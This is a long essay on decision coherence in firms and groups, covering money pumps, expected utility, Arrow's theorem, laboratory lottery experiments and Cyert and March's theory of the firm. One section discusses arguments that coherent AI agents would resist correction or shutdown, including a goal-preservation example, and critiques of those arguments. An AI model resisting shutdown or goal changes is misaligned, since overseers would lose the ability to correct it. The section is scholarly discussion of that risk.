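# Whether firms decide more coherently than the individuals who run them

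## What would it mean for a firm to decide coherently?

In decision theory, an agent's choices are coherent when they follow from one stable set of preferences, without cycles or self-defeating combinations. People's choices are often incoherent, as when they choose one lottery ticket over another and then ask a higher price for the one they rejected. Economists nonetheless often model companies, which consist of people, as consistent decision-makers. One possible explanation is that competition mainly pushes organizations to be consistent, since they have budgets, accounts and reviews to enforce it, and leaves the people inside them largely unchanged.

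A firm has no mind to inspect, so saying that it prefers something means only that its decisions, taken together, favor that thing. The evidence is the contracts it signs, the projects it funds and the prices it accepts, no matter who inside the firm made each decision.

### Transitivity, completeness and expected utility

Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers one option to a second, and the second to a third, also prefer the first to the third. A retailer that ranks a site in Leeds above one in Lyon, and Lyon above Turin, has to rank Leeds above Turin. Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, the agent either prefer one or be indifferent between them. A board choosing between a safer factory and an earlier product launch meets this condition for that pair if it prefers one, or if it values them so equally that an extra dollar on either side would decide the choice.

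Expected utility extends the standard to risk. It is the value of an option found by weighting the worth of each possible outcome by its probability. If *p*(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* under option *X*, and *u*(*o*) is its worth, then

EU(*X*) = Σ *p*(*o*) × *u*(*o*).

Suppose a project has an even chance of earning $10 million or losing $4 million. Its average payoff is $3 million, but a small firm might assign a utility of 10 to the gain and −12 to the loss, which would bankrupt it, with 0 for doing nothing. The project's expected utility is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1, so turning it down is coherent, provided the firm assigns the same utilities to the same outcomes next time.

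John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences take this form exactly when they satisfy transitivity, completeness, independence and continuity. Independence requires that the ranking of two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportions. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of them outweighs everything else.

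### The money pump

The usual argument for caring about these axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with what it had at the start and less money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of a job offer in 1955. The candidate holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 but prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, since it carries more prestige for slightly less pay, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 a swap, so after three swaps she has her original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

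A firm can lose money this way even if nobody in it has circular tastes. Suppose department A sells spare machine-hours at any price above $40, and department B buys them at any price below $60. A broker buys hours from A at $45 and resells them to B at $55. The firm still has its hours but has lost $10 on each. Both departments followed a consistent rule, and each got a price $5 better than its limit. But no single value of a machine-hour justifies both trades, because selling at $45 makes sense only if an hour is worth less than $45 to the firm, and buying at $55 makes sense only if it is worth more than $55.

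How much the firm loses depends on what the trade is compared with. If the two limits reflect what an hour earns in each department, moving it from A to B creates $20 of value, and the broker takes half. The firm is then $10 better off than if A had kept the hour, but $10 worse off than if it had moved the hour itself for free. Decision theorists call the brokered trade a dominated strategy because the free transfer achieves the same result and leaves the firm with $10 more.

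Gustafsson adds a condition that matters for firms. A money pump is compelling only if it works on an agent who knows the whole sequence of offers in advance, since losing to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of irrationality. The dean's simple scheme fails this test, because a candidate who foresees the last swap will refuse the one before it. Gustafsson repairs the argument by reordering the offers, so that the dean first asks for a fee to leave the full professorship in place and end the matter. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post in exchange, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. She can see that she would take the assistant post at the last step, and that she would therefore take the associate post at the middle step, because she prefers it to the assistant post. Refusing the fee would thus make her an associate professor, so she pays to keep a contract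 she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

In the machine-hours firm, by contrast, the managers collectively know both prices, but perhaps no single manager does. If either department learned the other's price, the broker would lose the business. Whether this is incoherence or ignorance depends on whether the firm counts as knowing everything its departments know. In practice, a good part of making a firm coherent is bringing together figures that separate departments hold.

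### Accuracy, profit and good goals

Choices or beliefs are coherent if they are consistent with one another, even if the beliefs are inaccurate. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) illustrates this with beliefs about AIDS. Someone who puts a 99% probability on HIV not being the cause of AIDS, and 1% on it being the cause, has coherent beliefs. A similar belief in South Africa's Mbeki government delayed treatment and, by one estimate, led to some 330,000 deaths. Someone who puts 99.9% on HIV being the cause and 1% on it not being the cause has incoherent beliefs, because the probabilities add up to more than 100%, but would have run a far better health policy.

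*The Coherence Side of Rationality* (Giustinelli and Rossi, 2026) draws the same distinction inside company plans. It compares forecasts that chief financial officers of US companies gave in quarterly surveys between 2001 and 2018 with what the companies later reported. The officers forecast sales reasonably well but capital spending much less well, and on average the two forecasts did not fit together. More than 80% of the officers gave forecasts close to some textbook rule of thumb, and of these, 41% were closest to a rule under which capital spending grows in step with sales. That rule leaves out the replacement of worn-out equipment, which typically makes capital spending grow faster than sales. Firms with such plans invested less and earned lower returns on their assets. This is a correlation, and consistent forecasting is narrower than consistent preference, but the firms were large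 and the officers were doing a core part of their job.

Coherence is also different from profitability. A family firm that will give up as much as $2 million a year, but no more, to keep its founder's plant open is coherent, even though this lowers its profit. The firm with the machine-hours might own a patent that earns $50 million a year and never notice what it loses to the broker. Coherence doesn't make a firm's goals good, either. A manufacturer that dumps solvent in a river whenever the expected fine is below the cost of disposal can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory.

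The standard also rules out nothing until somebody specifies what the agent cares about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that many kinds of behavior can be described as utility maximization, including that of an "agent" that does nothing at all. Even the machine-hours firm is coherent if it values paying brokers. It is easier to specify what a company cares about than what a person does, because companies keep accounts in money and have objectives that outsiders can often identify. Giustinelli and Rossi regard corporate planning as a good setting for studying coherence partly because executives of large, mature firms should know their firm's technology and agree on its aims. How far they do agree is an empirical question.

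### Why anyone asks

Much of the recent interest comes from a dispute about artificial intelligence. In coherence arguments, the losses that incoherent choices can cause are grounds for predicting that capable agents will come to behave as expected-utility maximizers. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is a standard statement. Its example is a hospital administrator with $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child and declines a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. Switching the money would save two more lives and leave $900,000 over. As long as his choices don't all fit a single price per life, he can make another such improvement, leaving aside options too large for the budget. Yudkowsky claims that an agent doing as well as it can, by whatever measure,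 will look as if it traded off the things it wants at consistent rates. He says explicitly that this doesn't settle what the agent should value.

Some writers infer that such agents would resist correction. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a more demanding definition, given by Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015. Under that definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops.

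*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives reasons to expect an AI to interfere with attempts to change its goal or shut it down. An AI that wants as many titanium cubes as possible has a reason to stop anyone from giving it a different goal, because there would then be fewer cubes. An obvious fix is to give it the goal of making cubes until somebody presses a button, then shutting down cleanly. But if the AI expects to score better on one half of that goal than on the other, it has a reason to prevent the press or to provoke it.

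Human behavior fits the prediction poorly. People have competed with one another throughout history, yet they still choose inconsistently. If competition pushed strongly toward coherence, one might expect people to be coherent by now. A possible reply is that competition has made organizations more coherent, an effect that studying only individuals would miss.

Laboratory evidence suggests a simpler reply, that individuals seldom lose anything by being inconsistent. Arkes and colleagues searched 107 articles and found no demonstration that anyone had been continually exploited through circular preferences. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals (the lottery-ticket inconsistency) and the principle they violate, only four tested whether the inconsistency left people worse off. In one of those experiments, the researchers traded against their subjects' reversals, and the reversal rate fell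 from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds. People may stay incoherent largely because others don't exploit their inconsistency.

### What the theorems leave standing

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the theorems cited in defense of the prediction do not establish it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes agents who satisfy the four axioms and implies nothing about whether agents who violate them lose anything. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. That leaves money-pump arguments, which Thornley thinks fail to establish completeness.

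Suppose a board cannot rank its old workshop against a portfolio of patents, and adding $10,000 to either side does not change that. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If the board were indifferent, an extra dollar on either side would make it prefer that side. A trader might offer to swap the workshop for the patents, and then the patents for the workshop less $10,000. The board has no preference against either swap, so it might accept both and end up worse off. It can avoid this by adopting a rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already given up, which would lead it to refuse the second swap and keep the patents. The rule never requires the board to act against its preferences, and it blocks every money pump of this kind. The board is still not an expected-utility maximizer, because its preferences are incomplete. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* credits Petersen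 (2023) with a formal choice rule that gives similar protection.

Gustafsson nevertheless defends completeness as a requirement of rationality, and the dispute is largely about whether rational choice may depend on the past. His arguments assume that it depends only on the options still open, whereas the board's rule takes into account what the board gave up. A company that keeps minutes could easily follow such a rule, so the fact that nobody exploits a firm is weak evidence that it maximizes expected utility. Thornley accepts, however, that cyclic preferences expose an agent to loss.

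Gaps also bear on corrigibility. Thorstad examines a separate proof by Thornley that, under assumptions including transitivity, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown if it prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects after a shutdown. The proof does not apply to an agent with a gap between the two, because that agent has no such preference. Thorstad also argues against the informal version of the argument. Staying on may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with others, such as respect for what people want, so resistance does not follow without assumptions about the whole set of goals and their weights.

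A weaker claim survives these objections. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, argues that some coherence pressure remains, though its strength is unknown and it may often be too weak to matter. Coherence pressure is any process, such as competition, exploitation, training or deliberate reform, that penalizes incoherent choices or removes those who make them. Grace argues that the prospect of loss changes an agent from within only if the agent detects the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to bother, takes the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences.

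The machine-hours firm could meet all four conditions. An auditor who compares the two departments' invoices will find the missing $10. At a thousand hours a week, the firm loses $10,000 a week, so the owners have a reason to fix the problem, and head office can set one internal price by memo. The professor can't change her tastes by memo, and she may never meet a dean like that one. But some of a firm's incoherence doesn't appear in its invoices. Grace's example is a company that cycles through three chief executives who evaluate everything differently, so it expands into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its core business the next. The company keeps undoing its own work, although no broker profits from it.

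Competition can add to the pressure to be coherent. According to the blog post *Agency and Coherence*, an incoherent agent without rivals falls into traps only by chance, but coherent competitors will look for incoherent agents to exploit. A comment on the post points out that coherence can also slow an agent down. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but needs 1% less time for each will finish a task of up to 68 steps without a mistake more than half the time, so it beats a flawless, slower rival more often than not. Firms use meetings and paperwork to stay consistent, and these can also cost more than they save.

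The idea that firms decide more coherently than the people who run them therefore contains two comparisons. The first is whether a company's decisions fit together better than its manager's own choices do. The second is whether incoherence harms a firm more, or drives it out sooner, than it does a person. Either can be true without the other. A firm with no competitors might be more coherent than its manager merely because a bookkeeper checks the sums. A firm under strong pressure might still be less coherent than its manager, because it starts out with departments that want different things, and even a committee of perfectly consistent members can vote for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

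## Are groups more consistent than their members?

When a firm leaves a decision to a committee, the committee has to combine its members' preferences or judgments into a single choice. This step, called aggregation, can create inconsistencies that no member has. Meeting as a group can also remove inconsistencies that most members have, because colleagues catch one another's mistakes.

### Voting on three projects

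Suppose the heads of operations, sales and finance have to choose between a warehouse, a software system and an export office. The head of operations ranks the projects in that order. The head of sales ranks the software first, the export office second and the warehouse third. The head of finance ranks the export office first, the warehouse second and the software third. Each of them has transitive preferences. But if they vote on two projects at a time, the warehouse beats the software, the software beats the export office, and the export office beats the warehouse, each time by two votes to one.

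Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore pick the winner. If the committee first votes between the warehouse and the software, the warehouse wins and then loses to the export office. Whichever two projects it votes on first, the project left out of that vote always wins in the end. An outsider could also run a money pump on a committee that keeps reopening its decisions, since a majority always prefers some other project to the current one.

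*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) uses the same three rankings to warn that pooled choices can look irrational even when every person is consistent. In a population split evenly among the rankings, two-thirds of people choose the warehouse over the software and two-thirds choose the software over the export office, but only a third choose the warehouse over the export office.

Cycles need not be common. If each of the three managers is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, only 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. The share rises with more managers and more projects.

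A different voting rule might avoid this cycle, but it will have some other defect. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered all rules that turn the members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking that is itself complete and transitive. He proved that no such rule can meet four conditions at once:

- The rule works whatever complete and transitive rankings the members hold.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
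- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is a different condition from the independence axiom of expected utility theory.
- No member is a dictator, whose preferences become the group's whatever the others want.

A firm can keep a consistent ranking by giving up one of these. The simplest way is to let the chief executive decide, which makes the firm exactly as consistent as she is.

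Another way is to award points, say two for a member's top choice and one for the next. Suppose three managers rank project A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. B wins with seven points to A's six and C's two. If somebody withdraws C, A beats B by three votes to two. The group's ranking of A and B depended on a project that had no chance of winning.

Sometimes the members' rankings are similar enough that majority voting causes no trouble. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting cannot produce a cycle among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a line and each member likes an option less the further it is from their ideal. If three managers' ideal budgets are $2 million, $3 million and $7 million, then $3 million, the median, beats every other figure. *Group versus individual decision-making* (Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak, 2009) reports a similar result from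 experiments in which groups decided how much to give back after receiving a gift. When the groups voted openly without discussion, their decisions did not differ from those of the median member. Options such as a warehouse, a software system and an export office are harder to arrange along a line than budgets are.

### Voting on reasons

A board can contradict itself even on a yes-or-no decision if it also votes on its reasons. Suppose three directors agree that the company should launch a product only if the market is large and the cost is low. They judge the two questions as follows.

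| | Is the market large? | Is the cost low? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director is consistent, the minutes will record contradictory conclusions by the board: that the market is large, that the cost is low, that the company should launch if both are true, and that it should not launch. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

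Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on connected questions like these if it must accept whatever consistent judgments the members hold, give all members equal weight, and treat every question the same way. They propose dropping the last requirement, so that the board votes only on the premises and derives the conclusion from them. In this example, the board would launch the product.

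Under this procedure, however, the company launches a product that two of its three directors oppose. The procedure also rewards dishonesty. Baker thinks the market is large but the cost too high. By voting that the market is small, she can reverse the majority on that question and stop the launch. The decision now depends heavily on who chooses which questions count as premises.

A consistent board does not necessarily make fewer mistakes. Suppose each director judges each premise correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. If the market is large and the cost is low, voting on the premises leads to a launch 61% of the time, compared with 49% for a direct vote on the launch. But if the market is large and the cost is high, voting on the premises leads to a mistaken launch 17% of the time, compared with 11% for the direct vote. Which procedure earns more depends on how much the company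 loses by missing a good product compared with launching a bad one.

### A committee of vetoes

In 2019, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described a kind of committee that cannot be money-pumped even though it has no single utility function. Each member has their own utility function and can veto any trade. The committee accepts a trade only if it makes at least one member better off and none worse off.

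After any series of such trades, every member likes the committee's position at least as much as its starting position. So if every member prefers more money to less, the committee can't end up with its original assets and less money.

The board that could not rank its old workshop against a portfolio of patents might be a committee like this. Suppose one director would veto swapping the workshop for the patents, and another would veto the reverse. The board then keeps whichever it already has, even if someone adds $10,000 to the other option. This is a preferential gap, which no single utility function can describe. The vetoes protect the board without the record of what it has given up that Thornley's rule needs. The committee meets all four of Arrow's conditions, but its ranking is incomplete.

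Its weakness is turning down good deals. Suppose the head of engineering would gain 10 from one offer and the head of sales would lose 1, while a second offer would do the reverse. The committee vetoes both offers if they come separately, although accepting both would leave each member 9 better off. In a 2023 essay with David Lorell, Wentworth argued that members of such a committee therefore have a reason to bind themselves in advance, for example by promising to accept whichever of the two offers comes along. Each such promise fills a gap in the committee's preferences, and with enough of them the committee would behave like an expected-utility maximizer.

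### Choosing between lotteries

Whether real groups contradict themselves more or less than individuals is a question for experiments. Many of these use pairs of lotteries that expected utility theory requires people to treat alike. Kuon, Mathauschek and Sadrieh (1999), in *Teams Take the Better Risks*, offered a choice between an 80% chance of 500 units of the experiment's currency and a 60% chance of 640. Elsewhere in the session they offered a 20% chance of 500 or a 15% chance of 640. Both chances are a quarter of what they were. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, someone who prefers the 500 in the first case has

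0.8 × *u*(500) > 0.6 × *u*(640),

and dividing both sides by four gives

0.2 × *u*(500) > 0.15 × *u*(640).

They should therefore choose the 500 again. Many people instead choose the safer lottery when the chances of winning are high and the riskier one when they are low. This is the common ratio effect, one of two paradoxes of choice under risk that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

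In *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999) had people choose between lotteries alone, then in pairs, then alone again. The pairs contradicted themselves in much the same pattern as individuals. With one exception, working in a pair did not make people more consistent afterwards either. According to Nieboer's (2013) review in *Essays on group decision making under risk*, the pairs chose the riskier lottery more often than individuals in all four tasks. That lottery also had the higher average payoff, so the pairs could expect to earn more without being more consistent.

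Kuon and colleagues (journal version by Rockenbach and colleagues, 2007) found a similar split between consistency and earnings. They compared 16 people deciding alone with 16 teams of three, mostly law or economics students. In the common ratio tasks, 12 of the 16 individuals and 14 of the 16 teams contradicted themselves at least once. Eleven individuals and 15 teams reversed their preferences between choosing a lottery and pricing it. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with such small samples only a large difference would have been.

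The teams were much more consistent than the individuals on one kind of problem. In one task, participants chose between 300 units for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of 500 and a 60% chance of 250. In another, they started with 500 units and chose between losing 200 for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of losing nothing and a 60% chance of losing 250. The final amounts are the same in both tasks. Seven of the 16 individuals switched between the safe and the risky option, but none of the teams did. Across this problem and a second one of the same type, 12 individuals and 4 teams were inconsistent.

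The teams also made better bets. In half of the lottery pairs, one lottery had both the higher average payoff and the lower risk. Teams chose it 73% of the time and individuals 56%. Someone who likes risk could choose the other lottery and still be coherently maximizing expected utility, so this difference doesn't show that teams are more consistent.

From videos of the discussions, Kuon and colleagues inferred that the teams mostly followed the majority, but that one member could often block a bad lottery by pointing to an alternative that paid more on average and was no riskier. To test this, they formed every possible trio from the 16 people who had decided alone and worked out how each trio would have voted. Majority voting would have picked the better lottery in 57% of cases, and majority voting with such a veto in 88%. The real teams picked it in 73% of cases, about halfway between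 the two. A member with a good argument evidently had more influence than one vote would give, but did not always persuade the team.

### What voting does by itself

A group might decide differently from its members because discussion changes their minds or merely because voting combines their choices. *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016) separated these two effects. The researchers divided 156 students in Rotterdam into 52 groups of three. All the students first made choices alone. Then 21 groups discussed similar choices and decided by majority, 18 groups discussed them and had to agree unanimously, and students in the other 13 groups kept choosing alone. Finally, everybody chose alone again. The researchers could use the first round of choices to calculate what each group would have decided by voting without discussion.

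In the common ratio tasks, deciding as a group made the students less consistent. Under majority rule, the usual contradiction appeared in 39% of the members' own first-round choices and in 56% of the group's. Under unanimity, the rate rose from 45% to 59%. Among students who always chose alone, it stayed at 39% over the same two rounds. When the group members went back to choosing alone, their rates fell to 43% and 50%, so the group decisions had no lasting effect on their preferences. The simulated votes showed contradictions in about 50% and 63% of cases, which did not differ significantly from the groups' actual rates. Counting votes could therefore account for the extra inconsistency.

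A group that decides by majority vote can be inconsistent even when most of its members are consistent. Suppose one member chooses the safe lottery both times, another chooses the risky lottery both times, and a third chooses the safe lottery and then the risky one. Two of the three are consistent, but the group contradicts itself because the safe lottery wins the first vote and the risky lottery wins the second, each by two to one. The board's separate votes on the market, the cost and the launch create the same problem.

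Baillon and colleagues calculated what would happen in a population where 30% always choose the safe lottery, 30% always choose the risky one, and 40% switch from safe to risky. Although 60% of the people are consistent, 56.8% of randomly formed trios that vote by majority would contradict themselves. Groups can also be more consistent than their members. If 40% always choose the safe lottery, 30% switch from safe to risky, and 30% switch from risky to safe, the opposite errors partly cancel out and 56.8% of trios are consistent.

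The result was different for Allais's other paradox, the common consequence effect, where groups took more risks than individuals but made consistent choices about as often. In these tasks, the first choice might be between €8 for certain and a lottery that pays €25 with a probability of 20%, €8 with a probability of 60%, and otherwise nothing. The second choice removes the 60% chance of €8 from both options, which leaves a 40% chance of €8 against a 20% chance of €25. Since both options lose the same thing, a coherent person's preference between them stays the same.

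Nieboer's review also found no general evidence that groups violate expected utility theory less often than individuals. One experiment used a task about introducing a new product, which is closer to business than most, and found significantly more preference reversals among groups than among individuals. Another experiment with a different task found fewer.

The same review covers experiments on whether people change their choice when identical outcomes are described as gains instead of losses. Groups were more prone to this effect than individuals in several experiments where all the members had first seen the same description alone and the group then saw it again. Groups were less prone to it in two experiments where they saw a different description from the one their members had seen alone. Another experiment found no difference. Discussion seems to help more when it introduces a second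 way of looking at a problem than when it confirms the view everyone already has.

### Problems with a right answer

Groups do considerably better on tasks where one member can prove to the others that an answer is right. Psychologists call these tasks intellective, and call tasks that depend on taste judgmental. Choosing between a likely €13 and a less likely €18 is a matter of taste. A group can therefore discuss each choice in a common ratio task sensibly and still contradict itself, because only the combination of the two choices is a mistake.

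Baillon and colleagues also gave their groups a task with a right answer. A player rolls a 20-sided die. Lottery A pays €35 on four of the sides, €30 on one, €5 on three, and nothing on the other twelve. Lottery B pays €35 on five sides, €10 on two, €5 on one, and nothing on the other twelve. B is better because it is the same as A except that the €30 prize is raised to €35 and two of the €5 prizes are raised to €10. B therefore stochastically dominates A, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. Anyone who prefers more money should choose B, whatever their attitude to risk. But a player who compares only the prizes sees €35, €30 and €5 against €35, €10 and €5, and may choose A.

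Students choosing alone in the first round mostly got this wrong. The share of right answers rose from 43% to 64% when students then decided in groups by majority rule, and from 32% to 49% when the groups had to agree unanimously. Among students who always chose alone, it rose only from 43% to 49%. Voting without discussion would not have helped at first, since most members were wrong. In the unanimity groups, a majority vote on the members' first choices would have been right only 22% of the time.

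Groups did better than students who never discussed the task only when a member argued, in effect, that one lottery was at least as good in every respect. This happened in nearly 40% of the groups. The members who had heard the argument continued to do better when they chose alone again, whereas in the common ratio tasks the effect of the group disappeared.

*Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2007) found that group size also matters. Players saw six face-down cards on the left of a screen and six on the right. There were two equally likely states. In one, four of the left-hand cards and all of the right-hand cards were black. In the other, two of the left-hand cards and none of the right-hand cards were black. All the other cards were white. The players drew a card from the left, put it back, learned which color would pay, and then drew again from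 either side.

Suppose the card was black and black pays. The chance that most of the cards are black is now two-thirds, which is also the chance of winning on the right. The chance of winning on the left is only

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9,

so the right side is better. If the card does not match the paying color, the left side is better. The 57 people who played alone chose the worse side 29.4% of the time. The rate was 24.3% for 30 pairs, a difference from individuals that was not statistically significant, and 9.2% for 21 groups of three. When the researchers simply asked whether players preferred a chance of five in nine or six in nine, 9 of 104 individuals chose the worse one, as did 2 of 66 pairs and none of the 21 trios.

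A simple explanation is that some people can work out the answer and always convince their partners, so a group would go wrong only if it had no such member. Charness and colleagues fitted this model to the results for individuals and pairs. The fit implied that about 17% of players could solve the problem and that trios would make errors 20% of the time. The real trios made fewer than half as many errors, so some groups seem to have found the answer without a member who could have found it alone.

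The same explanation fits the teams in Kuon and colleagues' experiment. A member can easily show the others that receiving 500 and losing 200 is the same as receiving 300, and the teams did well on that problem. Members could not give a similar demonstration for the common ratio tasks unless someone noticed that two separate choices were connected.

*Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews economists' research and concludes that groups come closer than individuals to the predictions of standard game theory and are less subject to biases and cognitive limits. Much of this research uses games in which one player has to work out what another will do. In one guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick 50 on average, the best answer is about 33, but if they realize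 this too, the best answer is about 22, and so on toward zero. A group member who sees this can explain it to the rest of the group. Charness, Karni and Levin report an earlier finding that groups learn faster than individuals in a game of this kind.

However, game-theoretic predictions usually assume that players care only about their own money. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, a 2012 review by Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, found that groups come closer than individuals to this standard, which combines rationality with selfishness. Coherence does not require selfishness. Someone who turns down $10 because the other player is keeping $90 may value fairness at more than $10. A group that accepts the $10 is closer to the game-theoretic prediction, but not necessarily more consistent.

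### Sticking to a plan

Combining the preferences of members who are each consistent over time can also make a firm inconsistent over time. Suppose two partners give equal weight to each other's wishes. For one, money loses half its value with each year of delay, while the other doesn't mind waiting at all. If they can have $100 now or $125 in a year, the $100 has a combined value of 100 + 100 = 200 and the $125 has a combined value of 62.50 + 125 = 187.50, so they take the $100. If they can instead have $100 in ten years or $125 in eleven, the impatient partner hardly cares about either sum, so they follow the patient partner's preference and plan to wait for the $125. When the ten years have passed, they will take the $100 instead, although neither partner's own preferences have changed.

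*Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (Denant-Boèmont, Diecidue and L'Haridon, 2013) looked for such reversals in 60 people who came to three sessions four weeks apart. Participants stated the smaller, earlier payment that they would value as much as €100 paid later. They also answered this question in groups of five, for €500 to be shared equally. Each group took four straw polls and then a final vote, and the median answer became the group's decision.

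Ten of the 12 groups counted as patient, meaning they demanded no compensation for waiting in most of their answers, compared with 30% of individuals. In the two direct tests of whether people changed their minds as a date approached, individuals showed a statistically significant change in one and groups in neither. But 12 groups are too few for a strong test, and a group that always treats €500 later as equal to €500 now has little opportunity to contradict itself.

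Denant-Boèmont and colleagues simulated a planner who averaged the members' preferences, and the planner's choices shifted over time much as the individuals' did, so averaging would not have produced the groups' consistency. The straw polls seem to have made the groups more consistent by moving members toward the patient answer. In 54% of cases, the group's decision was more patient than the member's own, so the members gave up some of what they wanted in exchange for a stable plan.

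One member may also make a whole group more patient. *Collective intertemporal decisions and heterogeneity in groups* (Glätzle-Rützler, Lergetporer and Sutter, 2021) varied how much each member of a three-person group stood to gain by waiting. The groups were more patient than individuals, and the effect came from having at least one member with a lot to gain.

### From student groups to firms

Most of these groups consisted of students who met in a laboratory for about an hour and had little at stake. Kuon and colleagues' participants earned between 20 and 26 German marks each. Managers know more about the decisions they make and have often worked together for years. Familiarity alone may not help much, though. Nieboer describes an experiment in which married couples chose between lotteries, first separately and then together. The couples violated expected utility theory as often as the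 husbands and wives did alone.

Firms have other advantages that the experiments left out. Baillon and colleagues presented their tasks in random order, so the two choices in an Allais paradox could be far apart, and a group could contradict itself without ever seeing them together. A firm that keeps records can compare them. A member could then show that the two choices conflict, which would turn a question of taste into something closer to a problem with a right answer. The group would still have to agree on which choice to change.

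Comparing two choices at a time is also a narrow test. *Collective Rationality* (Cai, 2025) is a registered plan for a broader one, with 320 participants in 80 groups of three or five. Participants will divide points between two accounts 25 times alone and 25 times as a group, at a different exchange rate each time. The researchers will then calculate how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove all the contradictions between the choices. Each member will also record their own choice before every group decision, which should separate the effect of combining choices from that of discussion, as Baillon and colleagues did. The registration, from October 2025, contains no results.

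The laboratory groups had a large advantage over firms because their members wanted nearly the same thing. In Kuon and colleagues' experiment, every member of a team received the same payment, and no team even discussed dividing the money differently. One of Nieboer's own experiments suggests that this matters. He gave people money to invest, and groups of three who shared the proceeds took more risk than people who decided alone. When people could discuss the task with two others but each kept the proceeds of their own investment, their decisions became more alike, but they took no more risk than people who had talked to nobody. People who make decisions together in a company often have separate budgets, targets and bonuses, so their situation is closer to that of the people who kept their own proceeds than to that of the groups who shared them.

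## What happens inside a firm whose departments want different things?

Members of a laboratory team that shares one payment have little reason to disagree about goals. In a company, however, the sales manager's bonus may depend on revenue, the factory manager's on unit costs and the warehouse manager's on keeping stock low. In the 1950s, researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, including Herbert Simon and James March, began to study how such companies make decisions. According to Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, Simon asked why organizations are more rational than their members, while March asked why they are less rational.

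Simon started from the limits of individuals, who can't consider every option or work out every consequence and so settle for an option that is good enough. An organization can split a problem too big for one person among specialists and let a superior settle their disagreements. March started from the conflicts that arise when those specialists come to want different things and can use the information they hold to get them. Gibbons thinks organizations can be both more and less rational than their members, but finds March's approach more useful for explaining how real organizations perform.

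### The firm as a coalition

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), March and Richard Cyert described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others with different aims. "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not," they wrote. Augier writes in *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School* that the project began as an attempt to improve models of pricing in industries with few competitors.

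The firm's members have to bargain over what it will do, and they often offer each other promises about policy as well as money. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins a majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. In a company, such promises often become targets. Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, lists the five that Cyert and March considered: production, inventory, sales, market share and profit.

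Cyert and March denied that firms weigh their departments' goals on a single scale and accept less of one for enough of another, as a firm that maximized expected utility would. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations, quotes a passage from their book in which they say that firms settle conflict without reducing the goals to a common dimension or making them consistent. They called this the quasi-resolution of conflict, and it depends on three practices. Under local rationality, each department deals only with its own part of the problem. Under acceptable-level rules, a department has to reach a target, such as filling 95% of orders on time, rather than find the best possible result. Under sequential attention, managers deal with one goal at a time, usually the one in trouble.

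The theory has three other central concepts. Uncertainty avoidance means that firms prefer reacting to recent results over forecasting distant ones, and use contracts and industry customs to make their surroundings more predictable. Problemistic search means that managers look for a new solution when the firm misses a target, start close to the symptom, and stop once they find something acceptable. Organizational learning means that experience changes a firm's targets and how it searches. Levitt and March (1988) add that an organization is more likely to repeat a routine that has met its target. An easy target can therefore entrench a poor routine.

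Cyert and March also expected departments to slant the information they pass on, and the recipients to correct for it. Suppose a sales manager who fears running out of stock adds 25% to a forecast of 1,000 orders. A factory manager who knows this habit cuts the 1,250 by 20% and plans for 1,000. The two distortions cancel out, but if a new sales manager sends an honest forecast of 1,000 and the factory manager still cuts 20%, the factory will make only 800.

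### A year at a heater company

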